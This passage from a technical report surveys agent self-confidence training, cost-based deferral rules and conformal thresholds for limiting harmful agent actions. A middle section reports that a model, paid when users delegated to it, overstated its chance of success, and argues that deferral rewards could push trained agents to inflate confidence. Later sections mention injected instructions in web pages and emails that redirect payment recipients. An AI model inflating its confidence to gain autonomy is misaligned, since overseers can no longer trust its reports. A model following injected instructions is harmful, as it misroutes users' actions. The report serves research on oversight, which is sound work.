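The experiments so far score confidence in an answer, while *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains an agent to predict, at every step, whether its whole run will succeed. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, writes its next action and then a confidence from 0 to 100. When the run ends, the reward compares each confidence with the outcome.

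The first experiment trained the model offline on recorded runs. It covered household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and simulated online shopping in WebShop. The control in the last column predicts success from only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
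| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

After training, the tenth of steps where the agent was most confident came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step did. But the control, which didn't use the agent's confidence, beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Training did add some information. After removing the part of the trained confidence that step number and length could explain, its AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, while the untrained agent's was near chance.

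Training with any of six calibration rewards gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, compared with 0.56 for training on the task reward alone. The six included the Brier reward, the absolute-error reward and one that used only the order of the confidences. Several rewards can therefore teach an agent to rank its steps, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the confidences are calibrated probabilities.

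#### Results with a live agent

The second experiment trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Four versions of the calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed runs last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. An agent that always stated the base rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version. The trained agents' Brier scores covered the same range.

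Some of the remaining error may come from an extra term in two of the four rewards, $0.4c(1-c)$, which pushes confidence away from 0% and 100%. Added to the plain Brier reward, this term moves the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward from $p$ to $(p+0.2)/1.4$. At a base rate of 5%, that is 18%, close to the agent's average of 16%.

The first three steps are a better test of ranking because the step number alone predicts nothing there. Training raised AUROC in these steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control rewarded only for correct output format. Training also helped the agent recognize hard tasks sooner, raising AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

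The agent did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The AUROC for this was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version met the study's predefined success criterion. On TextWorld, the AUROC improved early on, but the gain disappeared over the full run, and a control experiment left it unclear whether the calibration reward had caused it.

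The practical gain for deferring is therefore narrow. A trained agent can flag some hard tasks at its first step, before it has done much work on them. But if it attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, its success rate would be 35–36%, no better than the untrained agent's 36%. The results also give little reason to use this confidence to choose the best of several attempts.

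### What training leaves to be done

A team still needs to check a trained agent's confidence on labelled runs that weren't part of its training. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. If the check finds an error in the scale of the agent's numbers, the team can fit a standard correction. The largest model in these training experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much frontier models would gain.

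A second concern is that, if an agent's stated confidence determines how much it may do alone, other rewards could encourage it to overstate that confidence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Game*. They prompted gpt-oss-120b to act strategically and paid it a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it. They also gave the model its true chance of success, either 15% or 85%. The model reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was 15%.

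The same incentive distorted the model's confidence on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances of being right. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy doubled, from 0.096 to 0.192. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 74% were right, down from 87%. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.285 to 0.139, and a fitted correction couldn't restore the lost information.

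Arghal and colleagues instructed one model to be strategic, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces this behaviour. The argument that it could is based on the rewards. Suppose an agent may act alone only if it states at least 80% confidence, and training gives it one point for a success it achieves alone, nothing for a task it defers, and the usual Brier reward whether or not it defers. If its honest confidence is $p$, raising the stated figure to 80% lowers its expected Brier reward by $(0.8-p)^2$ and raises its expected task reward by $p$. The agent therefore gets more total reward by overstating its confidence whenever $p$ is between about 28% and 80%.

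A team can remove this incentive by training the agent in a sandbox where it finishes every task whatever confidence it states, and applying the deferral rule only after training. The incentive returns if the team later trains the agent on live runs where the rule was active.

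## Choosing when to defer from the costs of error and review

Whether an agent with a calibrated confidence of 80% should act alone depends on how much a mistake would cost and how much a review costs. If a team can put both costs on the same scale, it can calculate the confidence below which deferring has the lower expected cost.

### The basic rule

Let $L$ be the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $p$ the run's true chance of success. Suppose for now that the reviewer always reaches the right result. Accepting the run then costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and deferring it costs $c$. Deferring is cheaper when

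$$c<(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the error cost to the review cost. If an error costs five times as much as a review, the threshold is 80%. At twenty times it is 95%, and at a hundred times it is 99%. A team that can't put a price on an error can ask how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one. This rule minimizes average cost, but guaranteeing a maximum error rate requires a different way of setting the threshold.

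Calibration errors matter only when they put a run on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A team with few labels should therefore check the confidence levels near the threshold first.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes the chance $r$ that the result is still wrong after review. Deferring then costs $c+rL$, and the rule becomes

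$$p<1-r-\frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c=1$, $L=5$ and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, a review is never worthwhile. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. There, $r$ is the stronger model's error rate, and $c$ covers its computing cost and the delay.

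The team should estimate $r$ from the kind of case that the agent defers. These cases are probably harder than average, so a reviewer's overall error rate is likely to understate $r$. The error rate can also rise as the agent defers more cases, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for this when choosing a threshold. If the rule defers more runs than the reviewers can handle, the team should send them the runs with the largest expected saving, $(1-p-r)L-c$. When costs and reviewer error are the same for every run, these are the runs least likely to succeed.

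Costs can also differ between runs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost of rejection for each case. A coding agent's 500-line patch takes longer to review than a one-line fix, so the patch should have a lower confidence threshold if an error in either would do the same damage.

### The rule applied to the 200 runs

For the example agent, with $c=1$, $L=5$ and a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 80%. Using the agent's raw confidence, the team accepts the 120 runs rated 90% and defers the other 80. Recalibration lowers the ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% to about 50%, 40% and 30%, all below the threshold, so the team defers all 200 runs.

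| Policy | Runs accepted | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every run | 200 | 550 | 0 | 550 |
| Threshold of 80% on raw confidence | 120 | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Threshold of 80% on corrected confidence | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Defer exactly the runs that fail | 90 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

A team that trusted the raw figures would expect 12 failures among the accepted runs and a total cost of 140, but the actual cost would be 380. Correcting the confidence saves 180, though at these costs it also means the agent shouldn't complete any of this work without review. Only better discrimination could reduce the cost from 200 towards 110.

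Reviewer error changes the decision to defer only if it is large. Accepting one of the 120 most confident runs costs $5\times0.5=2.5$ on average, and deferring it costs $1+5r$, where $r$ is the fraction of these runs that reviewers get wrong. The two costs are equal at $r=0.3$, so the team should start accepting those runs only if its reviewers get more than 30% of them wrong.

The team could also keep the raw scores and move the threshold to about 99.8%, which corresponds to a corrected confidence of 80% on the Platt curve fitted earlier. The team would defer the same runs either way, but the corrected scale makes it easier to change the threshold when costs change.

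*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent whose estimates of its chance of success are too high by a constant $\mu$ behaves like a calibrated agent with a threshold lower by $\mu$. With an 80% threshold and estimates 20 points too high, the agent acts alone whenever its true chance of success is at least 60%. The paper also proves that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

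When the bias varies between types of cases, one threshold can't correct for all of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A team with enough labels for each type of task could set a separate threshold for each type.

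### Comparing the agent with the reviewer on each case

The rule so far uses one error rate for the reviewer, but reviewers are better at some tasks than others. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on both a tax question and a database repair. The available reviewer gets 5% of such tax questions and 40% of such repairs wrong. With $c=1$ and $L=5$, the thresholds are 75% and 40%, so the agent should defer the tax question and do the repair itself.

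Research on learning to defer makes this comparison for every case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training data includes samples of the expert's decisions, so the classifier can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the cost of deferring is $\alpha$ if the expert is wrong, plus a fixed $\beta$ for asking, which correspond to $L$ and $c$ above.

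The drawback is the amount of expert data these methods need. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, compared several of them on images of skin lesions, using 8,000 labels from each expert. Their alternative used 840 labels per expert. It lists the diagnoses that are still plausible for an image and chooses the expert with the best record of telling those apart. It was more accurate than all the trained methods with two of the three image classifiers tested, although the experts were simulated.

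An agent's reviewers would have to complete thousands of whole tasks to produce similar data. Few teams have the resources for that, but many could estimate $r$ separately for a handful of task types.

### Expected gain from intervening

Chow's rule treats deferring as a single choice about a finished piece of work. During a run, the decision depends on both the agent's risk of failure if it continues and what an intervention would change. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two runs that both have a risk score of 0.82. A stronger model could still rescue one of them. The other can no longer succeed whoever takes over, so the best choice is to stop it rather than waste compute on the stronger model.

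The quantity that decides is the expected gain from intervening now:

$$G(h)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{intervene},h]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{continue},h],$$

where $h$ is the history of the run so far and $U$ is the value of the outcome minus all costs. Intervening is better than continuing when $G$ is positive. If the reviewer's error rate and the costs are the same for every run, then $G=(1-p-r)L-c$, which is positive exactly when the earlier rule says to defer. Lin and colleagues note that a threshold on calibrated risk is optimal in a one-step setting, but that agents can face equal risks with different chances of recovery.

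Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with agents built on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. They replayed each run to a chosen point and from there separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. They used the results to train a score for choosing among the three actions. They changed only the training target and kept the same features, type of predictor and method of setting thresholds. Regret is the average value lost compared with the best action.

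| What the score learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The value of the expert taking over | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of the expert taking over, as two scores | 0.069 |

Among the points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%, and the score didn't separate the two groups. Recalibration couldn't separate them either. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even with newly chosen thresholds.

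That experiment used a perfect expert, but in a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over instead. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. A controller trained on the results of intervening handed over only 35% of the runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded.

The live result is promising, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers, because the controllers could also quit. On a scale where success scores 1 and failure scores −1, the better controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start would. The gains were much smaller outside ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer, regret fell by 0.019, and the interval included zero.

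#### Interventions that make things worse

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. If $f$ is the share of runs that fail without intervention, $u$ the share of those failures that it rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

$$fu-(1-f)d,$$

which is positive only when $f>d/(u+d)$.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a monitor that predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the monitor raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On HotpotQA, the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 35–39%, depending on the version. The other two models lost 0 to 7 points.

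They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. In the pilot for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, interventions rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, so intervening would help only above a break-even failure rate of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so a benefit was expected, and the gain in a full test on 202 tasks was up to 2.8 points. Handing a task to a person is a different intervention and may ruin fewer successes, but a team can test it in the same way.

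#### Waiting for more evidence

An agent in the middle of a run can also continue for now and decide later. If finishing the run alone would cost a further $K$ in computing, handing over immediately is cheaper than finishing when

$$p<1-r-\frac{c}{L}+\frac{K}{L}.$$

The threshold is higher early in the run, when the agent has more work left to do. But this comparison leaves out what the agent may learn from its next step. Shaikh's full solution works backwards from the end of the run and includes the value of that information. This can justify waiting even when handing over looks better than finishing.

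Waiting helps only if confidence becomes more informative before the agent does any damage. In the web-research tests described earlier, confidence was a poor predictor of success until the last step. An agent that only reads web pages can usually wait that long safely, but one about to send an email may have no later chance to prevent harm.

### Whether a mistake can be undone

Lin and colleagues give the examples of opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and emailing the wrong person, which may not be. Even if the chance of error is the same, the two actions need different thresholds because $L$ differs.

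Suppose a permanent error costs 100, undoing it in time costs 2, and a review costs 1. If someone always notices and undoes the error in time, the threshold for acting without review is $1-1/2$, or 50%. If nobody can undo it, the threshold is $1-1/100$, or 99%. An agent with an 80% chance of being right should therefore act if the error would be reversible and wait for approval if it would be permanent.

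The chance of noticing the error matters a great deal. If someone notices it in time with probability $v$, and undoing it costs $k$, the average cost of an error is

$$vk+(1-v)L.$$

With $v=0.9$ this is 11.8, and the threshold rises from 50% to about 92%. A backup therefore justifies much less autonomy if nobody checks whether the backup is needed.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a five-level scale for an agent's actions, from R0, which includes reading data, to R4, which includes disclosing information to outsiders and any action the system doesn't recognize. An action counts as exactly reversible (R1) only if it meets three conditions:

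- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or person responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Deleting a public message fails the last condition, because people may already have read it. Restoring a file can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, putting back a saved copy erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edit.

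The paper classifies 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 rated above R0, 115 were R4. These ratings are rough drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, agreed with 75 and put 67 at a higher level.

The scale didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. On 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, a system using it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. A team can use the scale here to see where a mistake would be permanent, but still has to estimate the cost of that mistake.

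### Whether models weigh these costs themselves

A team can apply the rule in ordinary software that reads the agent's confidence, or it can let the agent decide when to defer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice. They used records of human decisions in four areas: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. They used a fifth set, on moral dilemmas, as a secondary check.

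Each test had two turns. The model first predicted the human decision, usually after reading a sentence that gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, such as "91% of applications were approved". It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line relating the supplied accuracy to how often the model escalated. The model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate.

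| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

By Chow's rule, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it cost about 12 times as much. A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even at 100% accuracy. The prompts didn't state any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a team that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 percentage points without having decided to. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. The thresholds are approximate, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

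To estimate each model's confidence in itself, they removed the accuracy sentence and compared the new escalation rate with the fitted line. Of 304 combinations of model and type of case, 201 (66%) showed overconfidence. This measure is indirect, since having less information might itself make a model escalate more. Averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but on particular types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

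#### Stating the costs and training on them

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost, given the supplied accuracy.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
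| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only with both changes, while GPT-5-mini improved with each. With the best combination, GPT-5-mini still made the more expensive choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked better. The worked answers used to train Qwen3.5-9B took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film data, which wasn't used in training.

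This near-perfect result depended on the supplied accuracy figure. Without it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. Cost ratios as high as 50 inflate even that share, because escalating is then right for almost any plausible accuracy. At a cost ratio of 4, where the accuracy estimate matters more, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The trained model could do the calculation, but it still needed a calibrated probability as input.

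#### Why a stated threshold may have little effect

Other experiments found that models respond poorly to error penalties and confidence thresholds in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for errors rose, even when declining would have been better. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that named "I abstain" as a permitted reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point.

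The models therefore abstained often but didn't follow the rule. Without the extra line, some declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one. One model did this on up to 40% of the questions. Giving the models the probability that an answer was correct made little difference, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini's better results suggest that more capable models can use stated costs. A team can test its own model by changing the stated cost and checking whether the model switches between answering and abstaining on the right cases.

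Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using recalibrated scores, which guarantees that raising the threshold never makes the system answer more questions. This method clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the scores were calibrated on the same kind of questions. It did worse than that prompt at a threshold of 75% when the scores were calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another.

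## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Chow's rule requires a number for how bad each type of error is, and probabilities that are calibrated near the threshold. A team may have neither but still have to meet a limit, such as no more than 5% harmful actions. It can then use labelled outcomes to choose the threshold directly, without first turning the scores into probabilities. Most methods for doing this come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics. They work with any risk score, and their guarantee holds even if the score is poor, though the agent then defers more often.

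The basic versions assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labelled cases and the new case together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run usually aren't, and neither are cases from before and after a model update.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought conformal prediction to planning with language models. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, decides whether to ask in four steps:

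1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system reads the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is at or above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

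The cut-off comes from labelled scenarios. Suppose there are 400 of them and the team wants the right option to survive at least 85% of the time. For each scenario, the team records the probability that the model gave to the right option, then sorts the 400 values from highest to lowest. With $N$ scenarios and a permitted error rate $a$, the cut-off is the value at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-a)\rceil,$$

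which is 341 here. If the new scenario is exchangeable with the old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore at or above the cut-off with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. Nothing in this argument requires the model's probabilities to be accurate.

The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a cut-off that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate for a stricter target. With 400 scenarios, aiming for about 89% gives 99% confidence that the cut-off achieves at least 85%.

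For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability that the model assigned to the right option at any step. KnowNo keeps the right option at every step exactly when this lowest probability passes the cut-off, so the guarantee covers the whole task. This avoids the problem with multiplying step confidences.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned the simpler rule to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

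| Robot task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Decisions with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robot asked for help less often than under the simpler rule, but it still asked at least once in 92% of trials of the multi-step sorting task. The share of kitchen tasks completed also fell short of 85%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not whether the arm can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right option.

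When GPT-3.5 replaced the original model, PaLM 2, in the kitchen test, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time. But it asked for help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%, because GPT-3.5 tended to favour certain answer letters regardless of the options' content.

Much of the later work tries to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner so that fewer options survive the cut-off. Lin and colleagues survey other methods, which separate ambiguous instructions from difficult ones or combine uncertainty about a web agent's next step with uncertainty about its whole run. In *CAREFUL JUDGE* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the system learns from each human answer while keeping its error rate under control at every time step. It asked humans 25–81% fewer questions than other methods on four datasets, but its error-rate guarantee assumes independent cases and correct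 human answers.

### Limiting harmful actions with a risk score

KnowNo needs a list of options with at least one acceptable answer. Conformal risk control needs only a risk score and a label for each action, so it suits agents that click, type and call tools. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or swipe, a trained model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

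Let $h_i$ be 1 if labelled action $i$ was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The loss counts an action only if it is both harmful and executed:

$$L_i(\tau)=h_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i\le\tau\}.$$

With $n$ labelled actions and a budget $a$, the team chooses the largest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le a .$$

With 199 labelled actions and a budget of 5%, the sum can be at most 9, because $(9+1)/200=0.05$. The team sorts the harmful actions by risk score and puts the threshold just below the tenth lowest. If the set contains nine or fewer harmful actions, the condition holds at every threshold and the agent may execute everything.

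The extra 1 stands for the new action, which the formula counts as harmful and executed because its label is not yet known. A threshold that admits at most 9 harmful actions out of 199 therefore admits at most 10 out of 200 when the new action is included. By exchangeability, the new action is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is one of those 10 is at most 5%. The full proof also uses the fact that raising the threshold can only add harmful actions to those admitted.

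The formula also sets a minimum number of labels. Even with no harmful action below the threshold, the left side equals $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% budget needs at least 99 labelled actions and a 0.1% budget needs 999.

As with KnowNo, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 199 actions, if the scores have no ties and at least ten actions are harmful, the true rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets and exceeds about 8% for one in twenty. A team that must keep the rate below 5% for the particular threshold it computes needs a lower target rate or a method whose guarantee holds at a stated confidence level.

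#### Results on phone tasks

Feng and colleagues tested CORA with a 5% budget on 1,075 held-out actions. At the chosen threshold of 0.952, the agent executed 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all the actions were both executed and harmful, well within the budget.

A fixed threshold of 0.9 executed 957 actions (89.02% of all proposed actions), including 20 harmful ones (1.86% of all proposed actions). The calibrated threshold executed 967, including 26 harmful ones, so six of the ten extra actions were harmful. A method that chooses the largest permitted threshold uses up the error budget even when the extra actions aren't worth the risk. If the team can quantify the harm, it should compare the result with the cost-based rule and use the stricter threshold.

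In a second experiment, which tested different versions of the Diagnostician, the harm rate exceeded the budget. At the same threshold of 0.952, 93.30% of actions were executed, and 5.67% of all actions were both executed and harmful. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The count may have included actions that the Guardian had blocked and the Diagnostician then released. The threshold's guarantee covers only the first decision, so actions released later can raise the harm rate above the budget.

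The tests also show why a threshold can't be copied from one system to another. CORA normally treats the user's original request as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted. At the same threshold of 0.5, executed harm was 0.56% with this protection and 4.84% without it. Without the protection, calibration compensated by lowering the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378.

On Phone-Harm, a separate set of 150 tasks designed around harmful actions, CORA executed a harmful action in 4.37% of steps. The formal guarantee didn't apply because people wrote these tasks independently of the calibration data. Without CORA, the AutoGLM phone agent executed a harmful action in 3.58% of steps, but it executed only 44% of steps, compared with 80% for CORA. Among executed steps, the harm rate was 6.4% for AutoGLM and 5.3% for CORA.

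### What the 5% is a share of

Feng and colleagues' formula limits the actions that are both executed and harmful as a share of all proposed actions, including the ones the system blocks. This is weaker than the guarantee they describe, in which a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent takes autonomously. If the budget is $a$ and the agent executes a share $e$ of its proposals, the harm rate among executed actions can be as high as $a/e$. With a 5% budget and 20% of actions executed, a quarter of the executed actions could be harmful.

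The difference was small on the 1,075 held-out actions because the agent executed nearly all of them. The 2.42% of proposed actions amounted to 2.7% of executed ones. The difference matters most for a cautious system that blocks most of the agent's proposed actions.

A limit on the rate of harmful actions can also allow a much higher rate of harmful runs. If 1% of proposed actions are executed and harmful, up to 20% of runs with 20 actions could contain a harmful one. The formula also treats steps from the same run as independent, even when they are correlated. To limit the rate of harmful runs, a team can label each run as harmful or not and calibrate on runs, though a 1% limit then requires at least 99 labeled runs.

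#### Rare actions and small groups

An overall budget can hide a high error rate in a rare but dangerous category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studied attacks that plant instructions in web pages or emails to change the arguments of an agent's tool calls. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, such as the recipient of a payment, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation fell on these fields, a 1% overall budget would permit a violation rate of about 8% in them ($0.01/0.12$). In one test with a 10% overall budget, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every destination field the attacker had changed.

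Their remedy is a separate threshold for each type of field, which requires enough labels of each type. Fields containing passwords and other credentials were so rare that no calibration set had more than 22 of them. With 22 labels, the smallest budget the formula can certify is 1/23, or 4.3%.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions grouped by topic and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group eliminated the violations on one benchmark for two of three models, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

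### Limiting the error rate among accepted cases

Teams usually care about selective risk, the error rate among the cases the agent handles alone. To limit it, a team can count the calibration cases the agent would handle alone at a given threshold, and the errors among them. The team then finds the highest true error rate that would still produce that many errors or fewer at least 5% of the time. If this rate, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound, is no higher than the target, the threshold passes.

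The next table compares this test with the CORA formula. Both use 199 labelled actions and a target of 5%. The first column gives the number of labelled actions at or below the threshold.

| Actions executed | Harmful ones allowed by CORA's formula | Their share of executed actions | Harmful ones allowed by the 95% bound on selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 9 | 4.5% | 4 |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 1 |
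| 60 | 9 | 15% | 0 |
| 40 | 9 | 22.5% | Can't pass, even with 0 |

The 95% bound is stricter for two reasons. It limits errors as a share of executed actions alone, and it holds with 95% confidence for the particular threshold chosen, instead of only on average. It therefore needs more labels. The 59 error-free cases needed to certify an error rate of at most 5%, as calculated earlier, must all be executed actions, so an agent that executes a fifth of its actions needs about 295 labelled actions.

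Choosing between thresholds is also harder because raising the threshold can move the error rate among accepted cases in either direction, whereas it never reduces the number of harmful actions executed. If one of 10 accepted cases is an error, the rate is 10%, and if a higher threshold adds 10 correct cases, the rate falls to 5%. A threshold can therefore pass by luck, and this is more likely to happen to a team that tries 100 thresholds than to one that tries a single threshold.

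Some methods still choose the largest threshold that passes, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a related method that chooses the same way without a confidence bound, and constructs an exact case in which that method misses its target. The paper's fix is to certify a strict threshold on separate data first, then search only a limited distance beyond it.

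Kotte uses a simpler safeguard. The search starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it one step at a time, stopping when the test first fails. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the test passes the first unsafe one it meets, and the chance of that is at most 5% for a 95% bound. The team therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds, as long as it fixes their order in advance.

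#### A guarantee that holds throughout a stream

A threshold fitted once may stop being valid if the model keeps learning. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this problem for small specialist models that operators update during use, for example at a hospital with a contractual limit on faulty answers. An automatic checker marks each output right or wrong, and the method uses the marks so far to set the confidence threshold for releasing the next output.

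The method keeps a running account for each of 15 candidate thresholds, starting at 1. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the threshold would release output $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F_t$ be 1 if the output is wrong. The method multiplies the account by

$$1-\lambda_t A_t\,(F_t-a),$$

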